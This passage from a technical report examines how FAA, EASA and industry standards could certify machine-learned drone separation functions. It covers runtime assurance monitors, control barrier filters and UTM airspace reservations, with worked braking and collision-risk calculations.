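The safety continuum is the FAA's term for the range of risk that society accepts, from scheduled airline flights at the strict end to experimental aircraft and small drones at the lenient end. The FAA wants developers to gain experience at the lenient end. According to the roadmap, Level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for a system that could cause a loss of control. Since a frozen network can satisfy DO-178C at that level, learned separation between small drones over empty land may be closer to approval than one would expect from the airliner rules. This reasoning no longer holds if the drones could hit a crewed aircraft or fall on a crowd.

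The FAA also intends to use industry consensus standards where they suit aviation. Besides the joint standard from SAE and EUROCAE, the agency has proposed a standard for "black-box" validation, in which testers judge a network only by its inputs and outputs.

### What the FAA has issued since

In the roadmap, the FAA planned to draft two documents by the end of 2024, a memo listing points to consider and a policy statement in which it would ask applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss it early. Position papers on recurring uses were due in early 2026. The FAA set no date for advisory circulars, the documents it would use to tell every applicant what it accepts.

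As of early December 2026, the FAA does not appear to have published the policy statement. Its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on 28 September, but this is weak evidence because final policies go into a separate database and a draft may have circulated privately. The status of the memo and the position papers is also unclear.

The 2025 automation framework adds public principles and vocabulary but includes no method for applicants to verify a network. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify AI for uses such as collision avoidance.

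### Why a network has to stop learning

The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adjusting itself. The FAA can approve a learned network on a fixed body of evidence because the network that flies is the one the developer tested.

If the network keeps changing, a developer can show much less about its safety through simulation. A developer who simulates *n* independent encounters, in the same mix as real traffic, and sees no collisions can be 95 percent confident that the collision rate is below about 3/*n* per encounter. Three million encounters without a collision put that upper limit at about one in a million. If the network changes after every thousand encounters, the limit for each version is only about 3 in 1,000. Results from earlier versions would help if the developer could prove that a small change in the weights causes only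 a small change in behaviour, but that is hard to prove for a network nobody can interpret.

Because nobody can approve every version of a learning system, the FAA says assurance would have to cover the learning itself. It suggests this may take new regulations, such as ones on active monitoring or recurrent certification. In 2024 the FAA gave the problem low priority and expected it to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years.

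A delivery company has good reason to pool its drones' experience, since one drone's close encounter could teach all the others. How the FAA would treat the fleet depends on how the pooling works:

- **Engineers retrain the network, test it and release a new version.** This is learned AI. Each version needs its own assurance, so the company can release updates only as fast as it can test them.
- **A server retrains the network and sends out new weights every night.** The weights stay fixed during flight, but no engineer has checked them. The FAA's test is whether the algorithm is "under the direct control of the designer", so this would probably count as learning AI.
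- **The weights never change, but the drones share a live map of past close encounters and slow down near them.** The network is frozen, yet the fleet's behaviour changes as the map fills. The FAA's distinction does not clearly cover this case. The developer would have to test the network with the full range of maps that the fleet could produce.

Even when an update has been tested, old and new versions will fly together during the rollout unless the company grounds its fleet, so the company has to test them in combination. Two versions make three kinds of pairing, and five versions make 15. Durand called safe updating "the next big question", and regulators of driverless cars face it too.

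### The Overarching Properties

Applicants cannot trace the usual chain of requirements through the network, so they need another way to argue that the network is safe. The FAA and NASA are considering the Overarching Properties, three general claims that together would justify approving a product.

| Property | What the applicant must show | Example for a drone approaching a merge |
|---|---|---|
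| Intent | The requirements fully and correctly capture what people want | "Stay 100 metres clear" is incomplete if a drone can comply by hovering until its battery runs out |
| Correctness | The product meets its requirements in foreseeable conditions | The drone stays 100 metres clear in gusts and with late position reports |
| Innocuity | Anything the requirements did not call for has no unacceptable effect | A habit of speeding up to reach the junction first never causes a collision |

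In the roadmap, the FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. A developer can delete unrequested code, but not a network's unrequested habit.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the properties to a demanding example, a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft's nose on the runway centreline after touchdown. The team, mostly from GE Aerospace, did the work for the FAA, though the report is not FAA policy. They had covered a Level D system in an earlier phase, and for this one they assumed Level A, the level for catastrophic failures.

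Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, feed three separate neural networks. Each network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and the angle of its nose. A flight management system compares the three estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. A filter in front of each network blocks images that differ too much from the network's training data.

Paul and colleagues used a public neural network that other researchers had trained on flight-simulator images. It shrinks each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels and passes the 128 values through four small layers. It was trained on about 179,000 images and tested on another 26,000. Its squared error was about four to six times higher at night than in the other conditions. A version trained only on afternoon images did about 21 times worse at night than in the afternoon.

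The team then assessed safety from the aircraft down to the network. Losing steering or steering wrongly could be catastrophic. Either could result from the network misreading a slightly distorted image, or from the filter blocking an unfamiliar image and leaving no estimate. For each property, the team wrote a structured argument whose premises an applicant would have to support with evidence. The intent argument covers the requirements and the training data. The correctness argument requires a final check on data that the developers have not used. The innocuity argument requires a remedy for every failure identified in the safety assessment, either in the network's own requirements or in equipment downstream.

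Paul and colleagues mainly found that a Level A network cannot support the innocuity argument by itself, because a trained network will sometimes give a wrong answer to a normal image and has no information with which to detect the mistake. They therefore added the second and third networks, and required the flight management system to announce a failure if all three disagree for 10 consecutive cycles.

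This remedy depends on the networks making different mistakes. If two or three are wrong in the same way, perhaps because they learned from the same poor night images, the alarm won't sound. The public images all came from one simulated camera on the right wing, so they cannot be used to test whether three cameras would fail independently. The alarm also helps only if a pilot or another system can act on it, and one of the study's two scenarios has no pilot. Paul and colleagues describe the redundancy as a simple illustration.

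The study shows what an applicant would have to prove but doesn't prove it for a real aircraft. Its arguments cover only networks trained by supervised learning. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a list of possible failures is complete, and they leave open how to calculate a network's failure probability, how to test whether data are representative, and how to detect failures in operation.

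For a separation network, the downstream equipment would include the drone's own collision-avoidance system. Neighbouring drones' reactions also affect whether a mistake ends in a collision, and a company cannot write requirements for a competitor's drones.

### One separation function, two regulators

Suppose a company trains a network by reinforcement learning to keep delivery drones apart, as in the Dallas simulation. It then freezes the weights and installs the network aboard each drone, where the network chooses speeds on its own. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's approach as "standards first" and the FAA's as "applications first". The table applies their comparison and the two agencies' own categories to such a drone.

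| Question | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the company start? | With published objectives for learning assurance | With a white paper on this function, leading to an issue paper |
| Is reinforcement learning acceptable? | Not at first; early approvals cover offline supervised learning | No stated ban, provided the network is frozen |
| How serious may a failure be? | Nothing at Level A or B at first | No stated limit, but early projects should be low-risk |
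| What is the main evidence? | The data, the training and proof that performance carries over to new cases | The measured behaviour of the finished network |
| How does autonomy matter? | Level 3, which the formal proposal does not cover | "Alternative" automation if a pilot can take over the task, "autonomous" if nobody can |

The company could probably start serious discussions sooner with the FAA, but EASA would give it a clearer idea of what to prepare. Neither agency would require less rigour just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

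The FAA has told industry that it expects evidence on six characteristics of a finished model: precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and completeness of the data. Some of these are hard to apply to separation. Precision means how closely the output matches the expected output in the data, but reinforcement learning provides no expected outputs. Sensitivity is a problem because the drone's command must switch from "hold" to "slow down" at some distance, and a tiny change around that distance changes the output completely. The company would have to show that switching there is safe.

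Examining the finished network can still reveal faults that a review of its training might miss. Slides by Cofer (2023) describe a mathematical check of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The check showed that the network always turned the aircraft away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but failed to turn it away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

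The FAA's concern about the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard follows from this focus on the product. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency thinks the draft emphasizes the development process too much and evaluation of what the developer installs too little. Bezzecchi and colleagues want both regulators to accept one standard and run joint pilot projects, because a company that must satisfy each regulator separately may find machine learning too expensive. Their employers, Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, would all benefit from a single approval.

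### Whether applicants are left guessing

The main objection to the FAA's approach is that a company cannot know what evidence the FAA will accept until it has spent money on a project. The FAA settles this for one product at a time in an issue paper, and the next applicant may get different terms. The FAA concedes in the roadmap that uncertainty over acceptable methods is a barrier to adoption. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, welcomed the roadmap for its clarity but wrote that the FAA had "long since ceded leadership in AI to EASA".

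Some members of Congress have a similar complaint about certification in general. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving the issue paper process. The bill also calls for "stable policy" on subjects the FAA would select. Both houses were still considering it in August 2026.

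The FAA replies that general rules would be premature. AI techniques and their uses vary so much that a single guideline on evidence might be unusable, and nobody has enough experience to write a good one. For example, a rule based on camera systems could require labelled data for a separation policy that has none. Case-by-case decisions can also become general rules later. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* that in June 2026 the agency proposed adding frequently used approvals to its standards for transport airplanes.

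This reply is convincing for a function like the cruise-altitude adviser, which works the same way whatever other companies install, but it is weaker for separation. One company's issue paper might be based on neighbouring drones holding their speed at a merge, and a competitor's on them slowing down. Each network could pass its own tests and still mispredict what the other will do. The companies need a common assumption before either trains its fleet, and separate negotiations with the FAA may not produce one. It might have to come from rules for the traffic services that connect them, which the FAA addresses in Part 146.

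## Bound the behaviour at run time: the simplex architecture

EASA and the FAA both expect an applicant to vouch for the network through its training or its measured behaviour. Many control engineers would instead leave the network unproven and ask the regulator to certify only the conventional software around it, an approach called runtime assurance. In its best-known form, the simplex architecture, that software consists mainly of a monitor and a trusted controller that can take over before the network causes harm.

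The surrounding software can pass conventional certification because its job is much simpler than the learned policy's. A learned separation policy has to keep traffic flowing through a merge, while the software that replaces it in an emergency may only have to brake and hover. Engineers can write requirements for braking and hovering, trace them to code and test the code against them.

This shifts the burden of proof from the network to the braking routine, as a rough calculation shows. The two learned fleets in the Dallas simulation had about one near-collision every 12 flight hours. Suppose that each near-collision would have become a crash without a recovery, and that the target is one crash in 10 million flight hours, the rate for hazardous failures. The recovery can then fail at most about once in 800,000 attempts. That is still demanding, but engineers can analyse a braking routine.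 The calculation also assumes that whatever caused the network's error does not disable the brakes.

### From control upgrades to an aviation standard

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name "simplex" to a 1998 paper by Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan on upgrading control software safely while the system is running. In 2001 Sha applied the design to aerospace and summed it up as "using simplicity to control complexity". Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory adopted the term "run time assurance" in 2013 and set out the mathematics for calculating when to switch.

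By then the Air Force was close to putting a similar system into service. When the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts that the jet is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It contains no machine learning, and the untrusted controller is the human pilot. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, date its introduction across the F-16 fleet to 2014–15 and credit it with saving nine lives by about 2020. NASA researchers extended the method to drones and other hazards, and the FAA's enthusiasm for their work led to a working group at ASTM International, a standards body.

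ASTM published its standard F3269 in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*, applies to any "complex function" that has not gone through accepted design assurance. The function can be a neural network, a car part with no aviation paperwork, or a program whose source code is unavailable. ASTM wrote the practice for drones but suggests it may also suit crewed aircraft and ground systems, so a company could in principle put the same safeguards around a central traffic service.

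### The parts and the assurance each one needs

| Part | What it does | Example on a delivery drone | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Flies the vehicle in normal conditions | The learned separation policy | None assumed |
| Input manager | Checks sensor data before the other parts use them | Rejects a position that jumps 100 metres in half a second | Full |
| Safety monitor | Judges whether the flight is still safe and chooses which function is in control | Compares the distance to an obstacle with the distance needed to stop | Full |
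| Switch | Sends one function's commands to the autopilot | Blocks the policy's command and passes on the braking command | Full |
| Recovery function | Keeps the vehicle safe after a switch | Brakes and hovers | Full |

"Full" here means the assurance level that the complex function would have needed by itself. If a separation failure would be hazardous, all four trusted parts have to meet Level B. The architecture therefore keeps the same standard of proof but applies it to parts that can meet it. Nagarajan and colleagues say that a developer who has done some assurance work on the network may also get partial credit for it.

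For every condition in which the network operates, the developer must also have a trusted monitor that can detect trouble and a trusted recovery function that still works. If either is missing, the developer has to add it or prohibit flight in that condition. For example, a drone that recovers by hovering has no working recovery function in winds too strong for it to hold position. The developer could add an emergency landing function or prohibit flight in those winds.

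The monitor can check the network's commands or watch only the aircraft. If it watches only the aircraft, the evidence for the monitor doesn't depend on which network is flying. One of ASTM's aims for the 2021 revision was to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This could help the delivery company that wants to send its drones new weights every night. The company would still have to check that a new version doesn't trip the monitor more often.

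### When the monitor has to trip

The monitor cannot wait for a dangerous situation, because by then the recovery function may be unable to help. It has to switch while the vehicle is still in the recoverable set, the states from which the recovery function can keep it safe. It also checks only at intervals, so it has to allow for whatever the vehicle might do before the next check. The switching rule is:

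Reach(*x*, *u*, *τ*) ⊆ *R*

Here *x* is the vehicle's current state, *u* is the learned command, *τ* is the time until the next check and *R* is the recoverable set. Reach is the set of states the vehicle could enter within *τ*. The learned command passes only if all of them are in *R*.

Take a drone flying at 20 metres per second toward a fixed obstacle such as a crane. It can brake at 4 metres per second squared, the monitor checks every half second, and the drone must stop at least 15 metres short. The monitor has to trip at a distance of:

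*v*² / 2*a* + *vτ* + margin = 50 + 10 + 15 = 75 metres

The first term is the braking distance, and the second is how far the drone flies before the next check. If a check finds the drone 76 metres from the crane, the monitor lets the learned command through. At the next check the drone is 66 metres away, so the monitor trips and the drone stops 16 metres from the crane. If the monitor trips at exactly 75 metres, the drone stops 25 metres away.

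The formula assumes that the drone holds its speed between checks and that braking starts instantly. If the policy could also accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the drone might be flying at 21 metres per second by the next check, and the monitor would have to trip at about 80 metres. Each tenth of a second of delay in sensing, deciding or braking adds 2 metres. Speed matters most, because braking distance grows with its square. At 40 metres per second, the monitor must trip at 235 metres.

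Another drone is harder to allow for than a crane, because the set of recoverable states then depends on what the other drone does.

### Late trips and false alarms

In this example, the drone should start braking at least 65 metres from the crane. If the monitor trips one check late, at 55 metres, the drone stops only 5 metres from the crane. If it trips two checks late, at 45 metres, the drone hits the crane at about 6 metres per second.

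A designer could keep the monitor from tripping too late by setting the threshold much farther out, but the monitor would then stop the drone when nothing was wrong. One false alarm delays a drone by only 5 seconds, since braking to a halt and speeding up again at the same rate takes 10 seconds over a distance that normally takes 5. But the monitor makes 7,200 checks an hour, so a false alarm in one check out of 10,000 would stop each drone about every 83 minutes. A fleet of 20 would have an unnecessary stop roughly every four minutes, and each stop would put a stationary drone in the path of those behind it.

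The 2017 edition of F3269 directed manufacturers to minimise nuisance trips because they undermine users' confidence. It also treated repeated recoveries in one mission as a possible sign that the complex function was performing badly. Auto GCAS's designers accepted a smaller safety margin to avoid false alarms. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), the system acts only after a human pilot would have manoeuvred, so that it interferes less with the mission.

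Another option is to add a step between normal operation and a full stop. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a Collins Aerospace demonstration in which a neural network steered a taxiing aircraft by estimating the centreline's position from camera images. The monitor could command "slow" as well as "halt". Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft made fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. The engineers also tested the design in the afternoon with a network trained only on morning images, and the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

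The same step would help the delivery drone. At 10 metres per second instead of 20, its threshold falls from 75 metres to 32.5, so the monitor can wait much longer before triggering a stop.

### Correcting each command instead of switching

A simplex monitor either passes the learned command unchanged or discards it. A safety filter changes each command by the smallest amount that keeps the vehicle safe. Engineers often build these filters from control barrier functions. A barrier function *h* assigns a number to every state. The number is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Many times a second, the filter finds the command closest to the learned one that satisfies:

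d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

The constant *γ* sets how quickly the vehicle may approach the edge. The filter allows almost any command when *h* is large, but once *h* reaches zero it blocks any command that would reduce *h* further.

For the drone and the crane, *h* can be the distance the drone has to spare if it must brake to a stop 15 metres short of the crane, which is *d* − 15 − *v*²/8. If *γ* is 1 per second, the rule limits the drone's acceleration to 4(*h*/*v* − 1). The table shows what happens at several distances if the drone is flying at 20 metres per second and the network commands it to hold that speed.

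| Distance to the crane | Simplex monitor | Barrier-function filter |
|---|---|---|
| 85 m | Holds speed | Holds speed |
| 80 m | Holds speed | Brakes at 1 m/s² |
| 75 m | Brakes at 4 m/s² | Brakes at 2 m/s² |
| 70 m | Brakes at 4 m/s² | Brakes at 3 m/s² |
| 65 m | Brakes at 4 m/s² | Brakes at 4 m/s² |

The filter acts earlier and more gently, which suits traffic in which a sudden stop endangers the drone behind. (A real filter would need some extra distance, because these figures assume that it corrects the command continuously.)

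Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a related design on a modified F-16. Their system repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the jet's present state and measures how close the turn would come to breaking a limit. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

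The weight *λ* is close to 0 when the jet is far from any limit and rises to 1 at the limit. Blending doesn't need the optimisation problem that a standard filter solves at each step. It also avoids calculating how the safety measure changes with each variable in the jet's state, which becomes impractical for a model as complicated as an aircraft's.

During five flights in September 2024, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The system completed all 14 test points. In one test, it kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both limits. The measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft took a moment to respond to each command. Singletary and colleagues believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. However, the system was supervising a human, and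 its model of the aircraft left out wind.

For certification, a filter has some disadvantages compared with a switch. It can alter commands throughout normal flight, so a mistake in the filter can cause trouble even when the network is working correctly. If the filter relies on optimisation, the developer has to show that the calculation always finishes in time. There may also be no acceptable command, for instance when a drone has a crane ahead and another drone close behind, so the developer still needs a recovery function.

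### A learned avoidance policy in flight

Boeing and Collins Aerospace have flown a learned collision-avoidance policy under runtime assurance. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes the policy, a small network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Its inputs were the speed and heading of its own aircraft and of one intruder, and the distance and direction to the intruder and to the next safe point on the route. In training, it earned 100 points for rejoining its route without coming within a kilometre of the intruder, lost 10 for staying clear but missing the route, and lost 100 for coming too close. Training took about a million simulated encounters, equal to three years of flying.

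The policy then resolved 98 percent of more than 10,000 simulated conflicts. Most of the failures began with the intruder already too close. Osipychev and colleagues concluded that the policy needed a safety layer on top. But a safety layer can't save an aircraft that starts outside the recoverable set, so some of those failures might have happened with any recovery function. Preventing them would require detecting the intruder earlier.

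In the 2021 flight test near Moses Lake, Washington, a Cessna Caravan carried the network. In each encounter, the network proposed a route of 20 waypoints spaced 20 seconds apart, and a conventional backup planner proposed its own. According to Cofer's 2023 slides, the Collins software chose between them by predicting the intruder's path and the Cessna's path under each plan and assessing whether each plan kept the two aircraft well clear of each other. It then sent the selected plan to the autopilot. The scenarios included ordinary encounters, a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network.

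This design checks a whole manoeuvre before the aircraft begins it, whereas the monitor in the crane example checks half a second at a time. Checking the whole manoeuvre gives more warning, but it depends on predicting the intruder's path for up to 400 seconds.

The test is good evidence that the parts can work together on a real aircraft. It is much weaker evidence of how often they would fail, because the slides give no separation distances or intervention counts. It also did not involve learned coordination, since the policy trained against a single intruder that never reacted to it.

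### Proving the design and counting the work

NASA researchers have proved mathematically that a simplex design is safe if its parts meet certain conditions. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, wrote the proof in a program that checks every logical step. They treated the untrusted controller as a black box and reduced the safety of the system to three claims that a developer has to prove:

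1. The vehicle starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition holds or the recovery function can take over.
2. Whatever the untrusted controller does between two checks, the vehicle stays safe, and if the monitor then trips, the recovery function can take over.
3. Once the recovery function takes over, it keeps the vehicle safe for as long as it runs.

Slagel and colleagues proved these claims for three simplified drone operations. In the first, a drone brakes to avoid the one ahead. In the second, two drones meet head-on between buildings and one moves sideways. In the third, a drone that strays from the middle of its permitted airspace turns back toward it. That drone needs a warning band at the edge of that airspace, as wide as the distance it can fly between checks plus twice its largest turning radius. At 20 metres per second, with half-second checks and a turning radius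 of 40 metres, the band would be 90 metres wide.

The proofs can also expose requirements that a designer might miss. In the braking example, the team found that the proof works only if the interval between checks is no longer than the time the drone needs to slow from its top speed to its minimum speed.

The proofs assume a limit on the vehicle's speed, so they don't treat the controller entirely as a black box. If the network can exceed that limit, the second claim fails, so a trusted part of the drone has to enforce the limit. The proofs also assume idealised motion in one or two dimensions. Slagel and colleagues say they don't address the many difficulties of using runtime assurance in an industrial system.

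Another NASA study, which the FAA helped fund, examined whether the architecture saves certification work. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) sets out two plans for certifying an automatic landing function on a hypothetical electric air taxi, first a conventional plan and then one that uses runtime assurance.

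| Work | Conventional | Runtime assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and system activities | 110 | 110 |
| Software activities, small-airplane rules | 880 | 848 |
| Software activities, stricter criteria | 1,024 | 983 |

The saving on software is only about 4 percent in both cases, but the team estimated that a later change to the automatic landing software might need up to seven times fewer activities, because the monitor would not need checking again. A company that retrains its network every month would therefore gain far more than one that never changes it.

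These counts treat a quick review and a month of analysis as one activity each. Peterson and colleagues warned that defining the monitor's boundaries would take substantial effort, so the first certification could take more hours than the conventional route. Their recovery function also relied on a highly trained pilot flying with simpler controls. A drone fleet with no pilots aboard would have to automate the pilot's role and certify that automation too.

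### What regulators accept

F3269 is a recommended practice, and following it does not entitle an applicant to approval. The applicant writes the practice's requirements into the aircraft's specification, shows that the aircraft meets them, and asks the aviation authority to accept the result. The 2021 edition says that when ASTM developed it, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. ASTM expected the practice to offer a way to get such functions accepted.

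It is unclear whether any civil approval has relied on F3269. Companies seldom publish their compliance documents, so a drone maker could have used it without public record. The public evidence of support is mostly indirect. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term path to certifying advanced controllers, at least until engineers can prove the properties of neural networks. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) built an argument for certifying a neural controller with a safety filter under US military airworthiness criteria. Shield AI (2025), a military drone company, was flight-testing a system with several monitors and planned to offer it to customers by mid-2026, but left integration with civil collision-avoidance equipment to a later phase.

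FAA staff have helped to write the standard. Mike Vukas, a software specialist at the agency, contributed an example in which an autopilot keeps learning during flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a recovery function takes over, and the pilot is a second backup. The FAA's roadmap puts off approving systems that learn in service. The example suggests that a strong enough monitor might one day make such a system acceptable, though an example in an industry standard is not FAA policy.

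In Europe, regulators could take runtime assurance into account through the risk assessment for an operation. Under EASA's "specific" category, the requirements for a drone depend on the risk of its mission. The German Aerospace Center studied a cargo drone that flies only over unpopulated land, with a monitor that ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area. Because the monitor keeps the drone away from people, the operator can argue for lighter requirements on everything else aboard. That argument would be much harder to make for deliveries in a city.

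### Bad data, missing fallbacks and unused brakes

A monitor that relies on the same data as the network can make the same errors. In the Boeing and Collins test, both used the intruder's position from ADS-B, the radio signals aircraft send to report their positions. If an aircraft's transmitter had failed, neither would have had its position from that source.

Engineers reply that the input manager is meant to catch bad data. It can compare independent measurements and reject those that imply physically impossible motion. In the taxiing demonstration, separate monitors used satellite positioning, camera images and inertial sensors, and the system relied on the estimate with the highest confidence. A designer can also add known errors to the margin. If the crane's position may be wrong by 10 metres, the drone's threshold becomes 85 metres. These measures handle inaccurate data well, but they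 can't reveal an aircraft that no sensor has detected.

Some functions also have no safe fallback. A multirotor drone can stop and hover, but a fixed-wing drone can't, and an air taxi with a nearly empty battery can't hover for long. F3269 prohibits operation wherever no recovery function works. This is sound, but it might rule out most of the useful routes over a dense city. One alternative is to choose among imperfect options in flight. Ancel (2024) describes NASA tests of urban drone systems that work independently of the unassured autopilot, assess risk in real time, and carry out a contingency plan automatically or through the pilot.

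Cofer also asked in 2020 whether engineers can build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network. They can when the task is keeping clear of a crane, because the monitor only needs to check distance and speed. If the network picks a landing spot from camera images, the monitor would have to recognise people on the ground, which is the hard part of the network's job. In traffic, even braking may not be simple, because one drone's recovery can block another's. Researchers have proposed distributed versions of simplex for that case.

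Finally, a good network will seldom trip the monitor, so a fault in the recovery function can go unnoticed. Suppose a heavier payload has reduced the drone's braking from 4 metres per second squared to 3, so that it now needs about 67 metres to stop. If the monitor trips at 65 metres, as its design allows, the drone hits the crane at about 3 metres per second.

Developers can reduce this risk by forcing recoveries in tests. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for a proposed formation-flying test, calls for separate flights in which a scripted controller replaces the network, so engineers can test the collision-avoidance and boundary functions directly. Auto GCAS shows that a rarely used recovery function can work when a pilot needs it, although a count of lives saved doesn't measure how often it failed to act. A delivery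 drone can check its braking more easily because it has to stop at every delivery. It can measure its deceleration each time and move the threshold outward if its braking has weakened.

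## Certify the traffic service between vehicles: UTM and U-space

A regulator could certify an agreement between drone companies without examining any company's flight software. Under the agreement, no two drones may reserve the same airspace at the same time, and each drone must stay inside the airspace it has reserved. If both rules hold, two participating drones cannot collide, whatever software chose their routes and speeds.

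This approach suits learned policies because an inspector can check compliance without looking inside a network. The inspector would use geometry to check whether two reservations overlap, and position records to check whether a drone stayed inside its own. A company could therefore retrain its policy every night and keep the weights secret. The agreement would also give rival companies the common assumption that separate negotiations with the FAA may not produce. At a merge, both operators would know in advance whose drone had reserved the junction and for what time.

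Unmanned traffic management (UTM) implements such an agreement through digital services, without air traffic controllers. NASA, the FAA and industry began developing it in 2015, according to *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations* (Xue, Kuo and colleagues, 2024). The main technical rules are in ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), known as F3548.

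### One delivery flight

Suppose a drone carries a parcel 3 kilometres at 15 metres per second, which takes 200 seconds. The operator first turns the route into an operational intent, a set of airspace blocks, each with a start and end time. Five blocks of 600 metres would cover the route. The drone crosses each block in 40 seconds, so with 20 seconds of slack before and after, it needs each one for 80 seconds. Reserving the whole route for the whole flight, with the same slack, would hold every block for 240 seconds.

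The operator files this plan with a service supplier, which must find every other plan nearby. The supplier looks up the area in a shared directory, which stores only each plan's approximate location and the contact details of the supplier that manages it. It then gets the full plans directly from those suppliers. Each plan has a version code that changes whenever the plan does, so a supplier cannot file a new plan that was checked against an outdated copy. If two suppliers try to book the same junction in the same second, the directory accepts one plan and makes the other supplier check again.

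Two plans conflict if any block *A* in one and any block *B* in the other share at least one point while their reserved times overlap:

*A* ∩ *B* ≠ ∅ and [*start*, *end*] of *A* ∩ [*start*, *end*] of *B* ≠ ∅

If the delivery drone takes off at noon, it needs the third block from 12:01:00 to 12:02:20. Suppose a competitor already holds that block until 12:01:30. The operator can delay take-off by a little over 30 seconds, or route the drone above or around the block. Adjusting the plan to avoid such a conflict is called strategic deconfliction. Regulators decide which flights have priority and whether flights of equal priority may overlap. If equal-priority flights may not overlap, the operator that files first in effect keeps the airspace.

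Once the plan is free of conflicts, its status becomes "accepted". The supplier checks the plan again before take-off and changes its status to "activated". During the flight, the supplier compares the drone's reported positions with the plan, or accepts the operator's own reports.

If a gust then blows the drone out of its block, the plan becomes "nonconforming". The supplier alerts the other suppliers concerned and shares new volumes that show where the drone may go. These volumes can overlap other companies' reservations because nobody has had time to coordinate them. If the drone returns to a coordinated plan, the plan goes back to "activated". If it can't, perhaps because a motor has failed, the plan becomes "contingent" until the flight ends. F3548 does not specify what neighbouring drones should do in the meantime, because ASTM left tactical conflicts out of the standard's scope.

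### What the standard measures

Xue and colleagues list 125 requirements in F3548, two of which correspond to the two parts of the agreement. Where the regulator forbids overlaps, a supplier must verify that a new plan has none before accepting it. The operator must also draw up plans that keep the drone inside them for at least 95 percent of its total flight time.

A tester can check the first requirement by submitting overlapping plans. InterUSS, an open-source project, provides software that does this automatically. Its reports mark each F3548 requirement as passed or not tested. The FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template*, the form for its current approvals, requires a supplier that offers conflict detection and conformance monitoring to submit such a report from an accepted source.

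The 95 percent requirement still allows a drone to spend one minute of a 20-minute flight outside its plan. If two neighbouring drones stray independently, at least one can be outside its plan nearly 10 percent of the time.

The requirement also limits how long a drone strays from its corridor, but not how far. Suppose two drones fly side by side in touching corridors, each 100 metres wide, and their sideways errors follow a bell curve that keeps each drone inside its corridor 95 percent of the time. They would be less than 2 metres apart sideways about a thousandth of the time. An empty 50-metre strip between the corridors reduces that to about one part in 130,000. Xue and colleagues also conclude that suppliers should consider such buffers. But a learned policy's errors need not follow a bell curve. The drone could hold the centre of the corridor for 99 percent of the flight, then swerve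 300 metres to one side, and still meet the requirement.

Xue and colleagues therefore propose a further requirement on how a drone's position is distributed around its plan. With that, an analyst can estimate the risk for a set of test flights and compare it with a target:

collisions per flight hour = Σ *P*ᵢ*t*ᵢ / Σ *T*ⱼ ≤ target

For each pair of plans, *P*ᵢ is the probability of a collision given the two drones' likely positions, and *t*ᵢ is the number of hours the plans overlap in time. *T*ⱼ is the length of each flight. If two 20-minute flights are simultaneous and *P* is one in a million, the result is one collision in 2 million flight hours. Xue and colleagues call this the first method that connects F3548 to a target level of safety. The method depends on choosing test flights that are representative and complex enough, and choosing simulated training scenarios poses the same difficulty.

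ASTM estimates that strategic deconfliction makes midair collisions 100 to 1,000 times less likely, depending mainly on how often drones deviate and how many take part. If one in ten of the drones that a delivery drone meets is outside the system, even perfect coordination with the others cuts its collision risk only tenfold. A thousandfold reduction would require at least 999 in 1,000 to take part.

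If a supplier's system goes down, its customers cannot activate new flights, but their drones already in the air still have to land. Keeping several synchronised copies of the directory protects better against a broken server than against a flaw in the software that all the copies run.

### The US proposals

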